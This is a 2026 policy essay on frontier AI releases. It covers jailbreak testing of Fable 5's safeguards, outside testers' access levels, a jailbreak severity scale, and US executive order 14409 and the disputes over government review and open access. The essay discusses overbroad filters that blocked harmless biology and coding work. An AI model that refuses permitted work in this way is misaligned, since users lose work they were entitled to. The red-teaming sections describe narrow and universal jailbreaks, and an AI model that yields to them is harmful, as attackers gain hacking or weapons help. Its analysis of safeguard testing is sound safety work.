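In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 as well. In one of the new exercises, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews these technical reports in detail, agreed with the company but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz expects a sudden jump in ability at some point and doubts that this way of testing will catch it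 in advance.

He is right that a number is missing. For Mythos 5, graders estimated that the crop plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. For Mythos 5.2, the estimate was 15. The exercises were different, so these figures can't show whether the newer model is weaker. A threshold without a fixed test and a fixed score leaves the decision to whoever interprets the results. Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold as it learns more, but the threshold then gives outsiders less assurance.

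### Who attacked Fable 5's safeguards

To test the hacking filters, Anthropic wrote a set of realistic tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if an attacker failed, the safeguards were probably the reason rather than the model's lack of skill.

Testers looked for two kinds of jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do one forbidden task. A universal jailbreak works for most or all forbidden tasks in a field, which is much more worrying because the attacker doesn't have to start again for each task.

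| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them |
| Public bug bounty, which paid for jailbreaks | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
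| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of a set of short tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |
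| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly available jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

A test result depends on the attackers as well as the safeguards. The unnamed partner used jailbreaks that were already public and got no harmful answer to any single request, while the British institute's staff developed their own and got some harmful answers within hours.

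The largest figure in the table, over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, also needs some care. Anthropic announced this bug bounty result when it launched Fable 5, but participants had attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar but not identical safeguards. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks as a well-equipped criminal group would.

If a model's safeguards block all 2,000 independent attempts in a test, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.15%. (Statisticians use the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of attempts to get the upper limit with 95% confidence.) At that rate, 100,000 attempts would produce 150 successes. Real attackers may succeed more often, because they learn from their failures and can share what works.

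Testers also have to consider what the user gets after a block. The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes sense, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), because that model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But it is also easier to misuse. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. Most of these tasks were simple, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is dangerous, but it does suggest that attackers would have the most success with the fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the technology blogger paddo noted that every successful attack in Anthropic's later tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

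### How much outside testers can see

Outsiders can test a model only as deeply as the developer allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels:

- **AL1:** evaluators send prompts, read the answers and get minimal information about the model. This might be enough for a minor update.
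- **AL2:** they also see some of the model's internal signals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial information. This might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- **AL3:** they can examine all of the model's internals, retrain it and read comprehensive documentation. This might suit a very large jump in ability, or a release that depends on the test results.

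Outside evaluators mostly work quickly and near the bottom of this scale. The British institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Charnock and colleagues worry mainly about false negatives, where nobody finds a model's dangerous ability. More time would also reduce false alarms, because evaluators could repeat a test that gave an odd result.

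The testing of Fable 5 fits this pattern. The British institute called its findings interim results from a shortened testing period. It also warned against judging the safeguards' strength by how long it took to find a first jailbreak, because its staff had been adapting their methods to long tasks. Charnock and colleagues wrote about tests of what a model can do, but the same reasoning applies to tests of safeguards, since people who can see a model's internal activity can attack it more effectively. Anthropic's decision to sell Fable 5 to everyone depended on test results, which is one of Charnock and colleagues' conditions for AL3.

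Developers have reasons to limit outside testers' access. A tester who studies a filter closely learns how to defeat it, and a leak would give attackers the same knowledge. Supervising testers also takes staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers could handle most of these problems with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms. Even if testers had more access, the developer would still choose them and decide what to publish, which is one argument for independent auditors.

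### What the filters cost ordinary users

Strict filters make it easier to pass a safety check, but they also wrongly block some people. Anthropic's best-known figure, that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback at launch, includes both justified and mistaken blocks. It is also an average across all kinds of work. Anthropic had set the filters to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would have seen fallbacks constantly, while someone drafting contracts might never see one.

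Anthropic's refusal rate for Fable 5 also looks better than it is. On harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, the model refused 0.01% of the time through the API and 0.49% of the time in Anthropic's own app. But the test counts only refusals, and a biologist whose question goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, still gets an answer. The refusal rate can therefore be close to zero while many scientists never get to use the model they are paying for.

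*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in the newsletter Interconnects, said the filters seemed quite sensitive, judging by examples users had posted. The classifier that Anthropic added in June then flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By September, Anthropic was itself reporting some of the lost performance. paddo pointed out that in the company's own table, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because the hacking filters had interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

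*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large within two months suggests that most of the original blocks had done little for safety. Anthropic had more or less admitted this at launch, when it said it had accepted overly broad filters in order to release the model sooner. This was probably a good trade for most users, who got a much stronger model for nearly everything they do without having to wait, though biologists gained little until August.

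A developer can also use filters for purposes that have less to do with public safety. Fable 5's filters cover work on building advanced AI models, because Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who may have weaker safeguards. The company admits that it is unsure how serious this risk is, and the filter also hinders its competitors. Interconnects called this the damaging part of the safety story. Testers can't establish whether the company should have such a filter by measuring how well it works.

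### What "good enough" could mean

Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. People can phrase a request in endless ways, and a filter strict enough to stop every attack would also block much useful work. Anthropic compares jailbreaks to the flaws that all ordinary software has, but adds that software flaws are easier to find and patch.

Anthropic's filters block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Some jailbreaks get only as far as this margin, making the model do something that its filters should have stopped but that would help an attacker very little. If any jailbreak counted as a failure, every model would fail, and a developer could improve its score by narrowing the margin. A sensible standard therefore has to consider how much a jailbreak would help an attacker.

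One possible standard is how much time and money a jailbreak takes. Anthropic expected Fable 5's filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It aims to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that its staff can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This standard suits hacking, because a criminal campaign needs many successful requests and leaves a trail in the logs. It suits biology less well, because a single successful project could be a catastrophe. However, such a project would take many steps, which would give the monitors several chances to notice it.

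The standard also assumes that attackers go through the filters, and jailbreak testing would not reveal the risk of an attacker bypassing them. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

Another standard compares the model with what attackers already have. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets 0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the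 calculated level if it seems too low but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. For similar reasons, Anthropic's filters are designed to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, while leaving more room for searches those models could do anyway.

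This keeps developers from denying defenders what attackers can easily get elsewhere. But whenever any company releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models count as less serious by this measure, even though attackers are now better equipped. Every developer could meet the standard each time while the total danger kept growing.

Anthropic proposed the scale mainly for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. It has also used the scale to report that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The scale could become a rule for releases if the developer also stated in advance the highest level of known jailbreak it would accept, how long testers must search, and how much access they get. Outsiders could then check whether the developer followed the rule, though they might still disagree about whether the level was right.

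## Government review: officials examine models and help choose users

A developer that sets its own limit on acceptable risk makes money by deciding that its model is below it. Supporters of government review want officials to make at least part of the decision, because officials don't sell the model. Officials could test the model before release or help choose who gets it first, and in 2026 the US government began to do both.

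### Why officials might decide better

Officials know things that developers don't. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and helps defend American military systems. Its analysts may know which power companies a hostile government has already broken into, or which kinds of flaws that government's hackers struggle to find. A developer sees little beyond what its own customers do. Two models with the same test scores could pose quite different risks depending on what attackers already have, so a company that relies only on its own tests could easily be too strict or too lax.

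The people who would suffer from a bad decision to release a model have no part in making it. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, while the developer keeps the revenue from an early launch. This can happen even if everyone at the company is honest. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an *externality*, and governments regulate chemical plants and aircraft for the same reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, called the government's review framework "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public" in a post quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that verifiable evidence about AI's most consequential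 results should replace "institutional faith".

A government can also hold every developer to the same standard. Each company now writes its own thresholds and can revise them, as Anthropic did in August. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage.

Officials have mostly argued for review on security grounds. President Trump justified his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), by citing "new national security considerations" that require agencies to act together. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, strongly criticizes how the administration has used its power but accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model.

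The government doesn't profit from a release as a developer does, but it isn't neutral either. The NSA uses software flaws for spying, so it may want some of the flaws that a model finds to stay secret. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government is therefore a customer of the companies it reviews.

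### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to the models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited the New York Times. Later that month Trump called off the signing of a draft order. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports that under the draft, developers could give the government access up to 90 days before wider release. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

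| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | The Department of Homeland Security helps agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate" | Who pays |
| 2(d) | The Treasury forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches | Whether it has any say over access to models |
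| 3(a) | Agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | What the threshold is |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered | What happens if a developer doesn't ask |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | What officials may do if they find a problem |
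| 3(b)(iii) | Developers work with the government to select the trusted partners | Who prevails if they disagree |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model | Powers that officials have under other laws |
| 5(c) | The order gives nobody a right to sue | Whether a developer could sue on other grounds |

Classifying the test in clause 3(a) is easy to justify, because a developer or foreign government that knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and the questions might reveal which attacks the NSA worries about. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell in advance whether its next model will be covered, so it has to ask.

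The test also covers only hacking. A model that was very good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model under the order, however dangerous it was. The NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers is a good reason to involve it in judging cyber risk, but it gives the agency no obvious advantage in judging biological risk.

The 30 days in clause 3(b)(ii) come before the release to trusted partners. They don't limit the wait before a public release, although news reports often say they do. After the government's 30 days, the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. It also sets no standard that a model must meet at the end.

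Under clause 3(b)(iii), developers and officials are supposed to choose partners together. On the day of the signing, the law firm WilmerHale described these partners as "government-selected" in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. The difference matters a great deal for an applicant the developer wants and the government doesn't.

Clause 3(c) is the basis for the administration's promise that it isn't licensing AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, presents the promise as applying to the whole order and adds that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The clause itself only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a mandatory licence. They can still use powers they already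 have, which clause 5(a) expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order, even though the move seemed to contradict the White House's promise.

Clause 2(c) names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help, so the rural hospital imagined earlier would have a better chance of getting it than if officials considered only famous companies. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear how agencies would pay for the wider services.

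### Civilian testers and the NSA

Before the order, the main government tester of AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. The institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

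These agreements let officials examine a model and tell the developer what they found, but gave officials no power to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements also did not provide for publishing the results. Some frontier developers had no agreement.

The order gave the civilian testers a smaller part. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, lead the work on covered models and consult the Commerce Department, among others. Later in June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. By late August the NSA had a key role in the new testing programme. *NSA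 wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She supports government review but objects to the choice of agency. Her objection is a good one, because outsiders can check very little of what the NSA does. The NSA knows more about attacks than a standards office does, but it could supply that knowledge without running the process. Its staff could write and mark the classified test, while a civilian office decided how to act on the result and published its reasons.

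Whoever runs the reviews also needs enough skilled staff. Thirty days is much longer than the few days outside evaluators have had with some models, but the extra time helps only if those staff are available. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear who would do the technical work and with what resources. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems would give attackers a new target, so a badly protected review could leak the abilities it was meant to contain.

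### The framework the White House kept private

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline. The administration wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials explained the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies.

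Outsiders know only what people briefed on those meetings have disclosed. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, they described a covered model as one that is closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, and said that the framework didn't clearly define the last two terms. Outsiders can't tell whether "national security" includes biology, which the order's hacking test leaves out. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in each review, so a developer may not know whose opinion matters most.

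During the 30 days, a high-security facility would hold the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. Employees would also have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would make this limit one of the more important safety measures in the framework. Companies normally use a new model internally for weeks or months before anyone else sees it, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. But officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Reviewers would then test something close to what customers will get, though the riskiest period of internal use may already be over.

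The framework's limited coverage weakens the argument that government can hold everyone to one standard. It excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them once they are released. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it too, and Chinese developers have no reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Officials were considering extending it to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Without that extension, the common standard applies mainly to a handful of American companies that already had the strictest safeguards.

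Smaller American developers were unsure whether their exclusion would help or hurt them. Facing fewer obstacles could help them catch up, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies officials hadn't briefed also had to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to volunteer.

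Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that the document raised national security concerns and would change as the technology did. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". He is right to separate the two, because officials could publish how a developer applies, who reviews the model and how long each step takes without revealing the test questions. A framework that changes often is also easier to follow if each version is public, and software companies routinely publish revised rules. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups had asked for publication by early September, as Stan reported.

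The order doesn't require the White House to publish anything except the order itself. Allied governments were among those who didn't know what to expect. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July the administration announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that clause 2(d) called for. Its job is to collect reports of software flaws from industry and government, check them, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the patches. This could reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws and keep companies from scanning the same code twice. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

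Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't specified who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second omission is serious because a list of unpatched flaws in American infrastructure would be very valuable to an attacker. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first.

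CNBC reported in July, citing two sources, that the administration was dictating access. The report also described a much larger role for Gold Eagle. One anonymous source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. CNBC also cited one person who predicted that future rollouts under Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval of each partner.

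The evidence for the first claim is better than for the other two. Neither clause 2(d) nor the launch announcement by the White House (2026) mentions access to models, and clause 3(b)(iii), on choosing partners, is in a different part of the order. Quartz and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated the story that Gold Eagle approves partners, and The Next Web argued that the government had gained "de facto distribution authority" without legislation. Both relied on CNBC's sources, so the three articles amount to one anonymous account. Officials may well have helped choose users without going through the clearinghouse.

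The White House denied that it approves releases. An official told CNBC, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, that companies take part in tests and meetings voluntarily and that they alone decide the "timing and scope of releases". "Scope" seems to include who gets a model. If so, the denial directly contradicts CNBC's sources and is hard to reconcile with a process in which a company waits for officials to accept its list of customers.

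### Advice, request, order, licence

People on both sides of this argument use "approval" to mean several things. These are easiest to tell apart by what the developer may lawfully do and what happens if officials never reply.

| | What officials do | May the developer release anyway? | If officials never reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Tell the developer what their tests found | Yes | The release goes ahead |
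| Request | Ask the developer to delay or limit a release | Yes | The release goes ahead |
| Order | Use a legal power to forbid or require something | No, unless a court blocks the order | The release goes ahead |
| Licence | Grant or refuse permission that the law requires in advance | Only with permission | The release waits |

CAISI's test results are advisory. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol in June after a request. The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June was an order, and it led Anthropic to take two models offline.

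The last column matters because governments are often slow. Officials who want to stop a release by order have to act, name a legal power and usually defend the order if the developer sues. Under a licensing system, they can stop a release by not processing the application. Licensing therefore gives much more power to a busy or reluctant official, even if both systems would block exactly the same models.

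The US Commerce Department imposes export controls by order, and a company then generally needs a licence to supply the controlled product to the people the order covers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could reach other developers, but the controls applied to two models from one company. No US law requires every developer to get permission before releasing a strong model. A president who wanted such a rule would probably need Congress, because American courts expect clear authorisation in law for rules with such large economic effects.

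### Whether developers can refuse

On paper, developers can refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service described the order as "stopping short of formal licensing", and WilmerHale advised clients that developers who took part would still control when they released their models. The research service also worried that major developers might decline to participate, leaving gaps in the government's coverage.

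Critics look at what happens to a company that refuses. Conner made the fullest version of this argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He wrote that no single step amounted to a licence, but that the steps together did. The government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit a launch, and OpenAI agreed. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. By the test in the table above, this looked like a licence, because OpenAI waited for officials to answer before the broad release.

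The Associated Press reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the model. OpenAI said that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which doesn't necessarily mean that officials could veto them. But OpenAI also said that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", as O'Brien reported, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". These comments suggest that OpenAI would probably have launched the model as planned if it had felt free to refuse.

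Besides permission to release a model, companies want the government's goodwill and contracts. A source told Axios that the framework relied on developers wanting to be in the government's "good graces". In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) described technology companies pitching safety ideas to keep federal contracts, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. WilmerHale expected the voluntary terms to become part of government purchasing standards and contracts. Developers could then still refuse the review, but they might lose some of their biggest customers.

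Conner is one of several critics, and they don't all belong to the same party. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had written soon after the signing that the order was "teeing up the infrastructure" for licensing. Thierer mainly worries that government will slow innovation, while Conner mainly worries that a president could abuse the power, for example by secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election.

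The critics are right about the pressure on developers, though "licence" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A licensing law normally tells applicants what they have to show, how long officials can take and where to appeal. A developer negotiating with the White House in 2026 had none of these protections, and clause 5(c) prevented it from going to court to enforce the order's promises. The government was making a request that it could follow with a command. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to pull back access even after it lifted the controls on Anthropic. Because officials had already used this power, they didn't need to mention it when making later requests.

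For people who support government review in principle, this is a reason to want a more formal system. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. A developer would then face a prohibition, which is stricter than a request, but could find out the reasons for it and challenge it.

### The position in December 2026

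The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner's list of unanswered questions that day included which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become more pressing after the White House's September request about British testers. By early December, Congress had passed none of the bills that would give officials a general power to approve releases.

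The companies' published rules don't support the strongest version of what CNBC's source predicted in July. Anthropic involves the US government only in reviews for its highest security tier, and OpenAI doesn't list government approval among its criteria for Daybreak. Officials could still be choosing the partners who get models before release, because those partners are on a separate list that neither the companies nor the White House publishes. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called a place on that list possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, though outsiders don't know how the programme works. There is no published application form for an organisation, such as a hospital, that wants to become a trusted partner.

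## Open access by default, and whether restriction buys time

An organisation that wants one of the strongest models usually has to show that it deserves access. Supporters of open access would instead let anyone use a model unless there was a strong reason to restrict it. Some only want developers to sell their hosted models to everyone, without waiting lists or approved partners. Others want developers to publish the weights.

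Opponents of open access by default mainly reply that a delay gives defenders time to fix their software before attackers get the same tools. This claim can be tested largely with dates and counts, and by December 2026 there was enough evidence to check much of it.

### Power in a few hands

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for open AI on grounds of ownership. Its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, writes that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, began because one company tried to own the "front door to the web", and he thinks the same thing is happening with AI. He describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Neither group needed a company's permission,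 and no company can cut them off.

Even officials who study the dangers accept much of this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that providers can't change or withdraw an open model that people rely on. Some of the institute's safety research also requires access to model weights.

But a model that recognises cassava disease can't be used to break into a bank's computers. Krikorian's examples are a very good reason to leave most AI unrestricted, and a much weaker reason to publish the few models that can write exploits.

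For those few models, the complaint about power mainly concerns who gets chosen. When the US government let Mythos 5 return in June, it went to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, including many Fortune 500 companies, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). RUSI warned that without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate alone, making it easier for officials to shape what it sells and to whom.

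Publishing weights would spread this power less widely than one might expect. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The rural hospital imagined earlier could not run a model that large on its own machines and would have to rent it from a cloud company. But many companies could offer the same model, so no single company could deny the hospital access to it.

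### The free-speech argument

American civil-liberties lawyers can draw on a legal dispute from the 1990s, when the US government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program's source code. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that his code was speech and that the licensing scheme was a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code.

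A developer could argue that a file of weights is also a publication, so an order not to supply it is a prior restraint. Users have a claim too, since someone who reads a model's answer about how an attack works is receiving information.

The comparison with source code is imperfect because programmers can read source code to learn how something works, but they can't learn how a model works by reading its trillions of weights. Courts have also let the government restrict code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A judge could easily treat a model that breaks into computers the same way.

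The First Amendment also restricts only the government, so it might help a developer challenge an order like the one in June, but it gives a rejected applicant no claim against Anthropic or OpenAI. Informal requests from officials are harder to classify. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech. A developer that limited a release after a call from the White House could argue this, but it would have to prove coercion and be willing to sue a government it wants as a customer.

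Kevin Bankston, a civil-liberties advocate at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, led with an economic objection to the June restrictions rather than a constitutional one. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported his response as "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market".

### David Sacks and the race with China

The best-known economic objection came from David Sacks, an AI investor and Trump's former "AI czar" who still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In June he warned against an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. He said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore mattered.

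On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). The next day Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. He wanted "permissionless innovation", which he credited for America's success with the internet, and targeted measures against particular risks. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he also blamed "companies seeking regulatory capture", or rules written to suit themselves. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests.

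His suspicion isn't unreasonable, because a large developer can afford tests that would ruin a small one. But Anthropic's proposal would have applied to Anthropic too, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue.

Kimi K3 is weaker evidence for Sacks than it first seems, because skill at building web pages doesn't imply skill at hacking, where it was well behind the best American models. His figure of six to nine months is also close to Anthropic's estimate, in June, that competitors would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Sacks considers those months a lead that regulation could waste, while Anthropic wants to use them for patching. A developer can do some of both by building its next model while vetted defenders use the current one. Its main loss is revenue from the public release, which matters because the race is so expensive.

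Sacks has a stronger case about the limits of American rules, because US regulators can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. In late July the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). By September, Krikorian wrote, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. A ban would have restricted American companies that wanted a cheap model, but a foreign hacker with a downloaded copy would have ignored it.

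### Marginal risk

Many supporters of open access accept that a model could help someone do harm. They want to know its *marginal risk*, which is how much more harm it allows than a search engine, existing hacking tools or the models already on sale. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor starts with a specific threat, works out how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and then looks for evidence of what the model adds. The assessor must also consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state any assumptions.

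Several facts suggest that restricting Mythos Preview had less effect on marginal risk than Anthropic implied. RUSI, citing Anthropic's own report, recounts that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets, using a model that was already on sale and software the group had built around it. According to VulnCheck, a firm that tracks software flaws, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models, and he objected that Anthropic released too few details for anyone to check.

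Anthropic's evidence doesn't support Schneier's claim that Mythos was no better than public models at finding flaws, though Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of them. Mozilla's engineers found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as they had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

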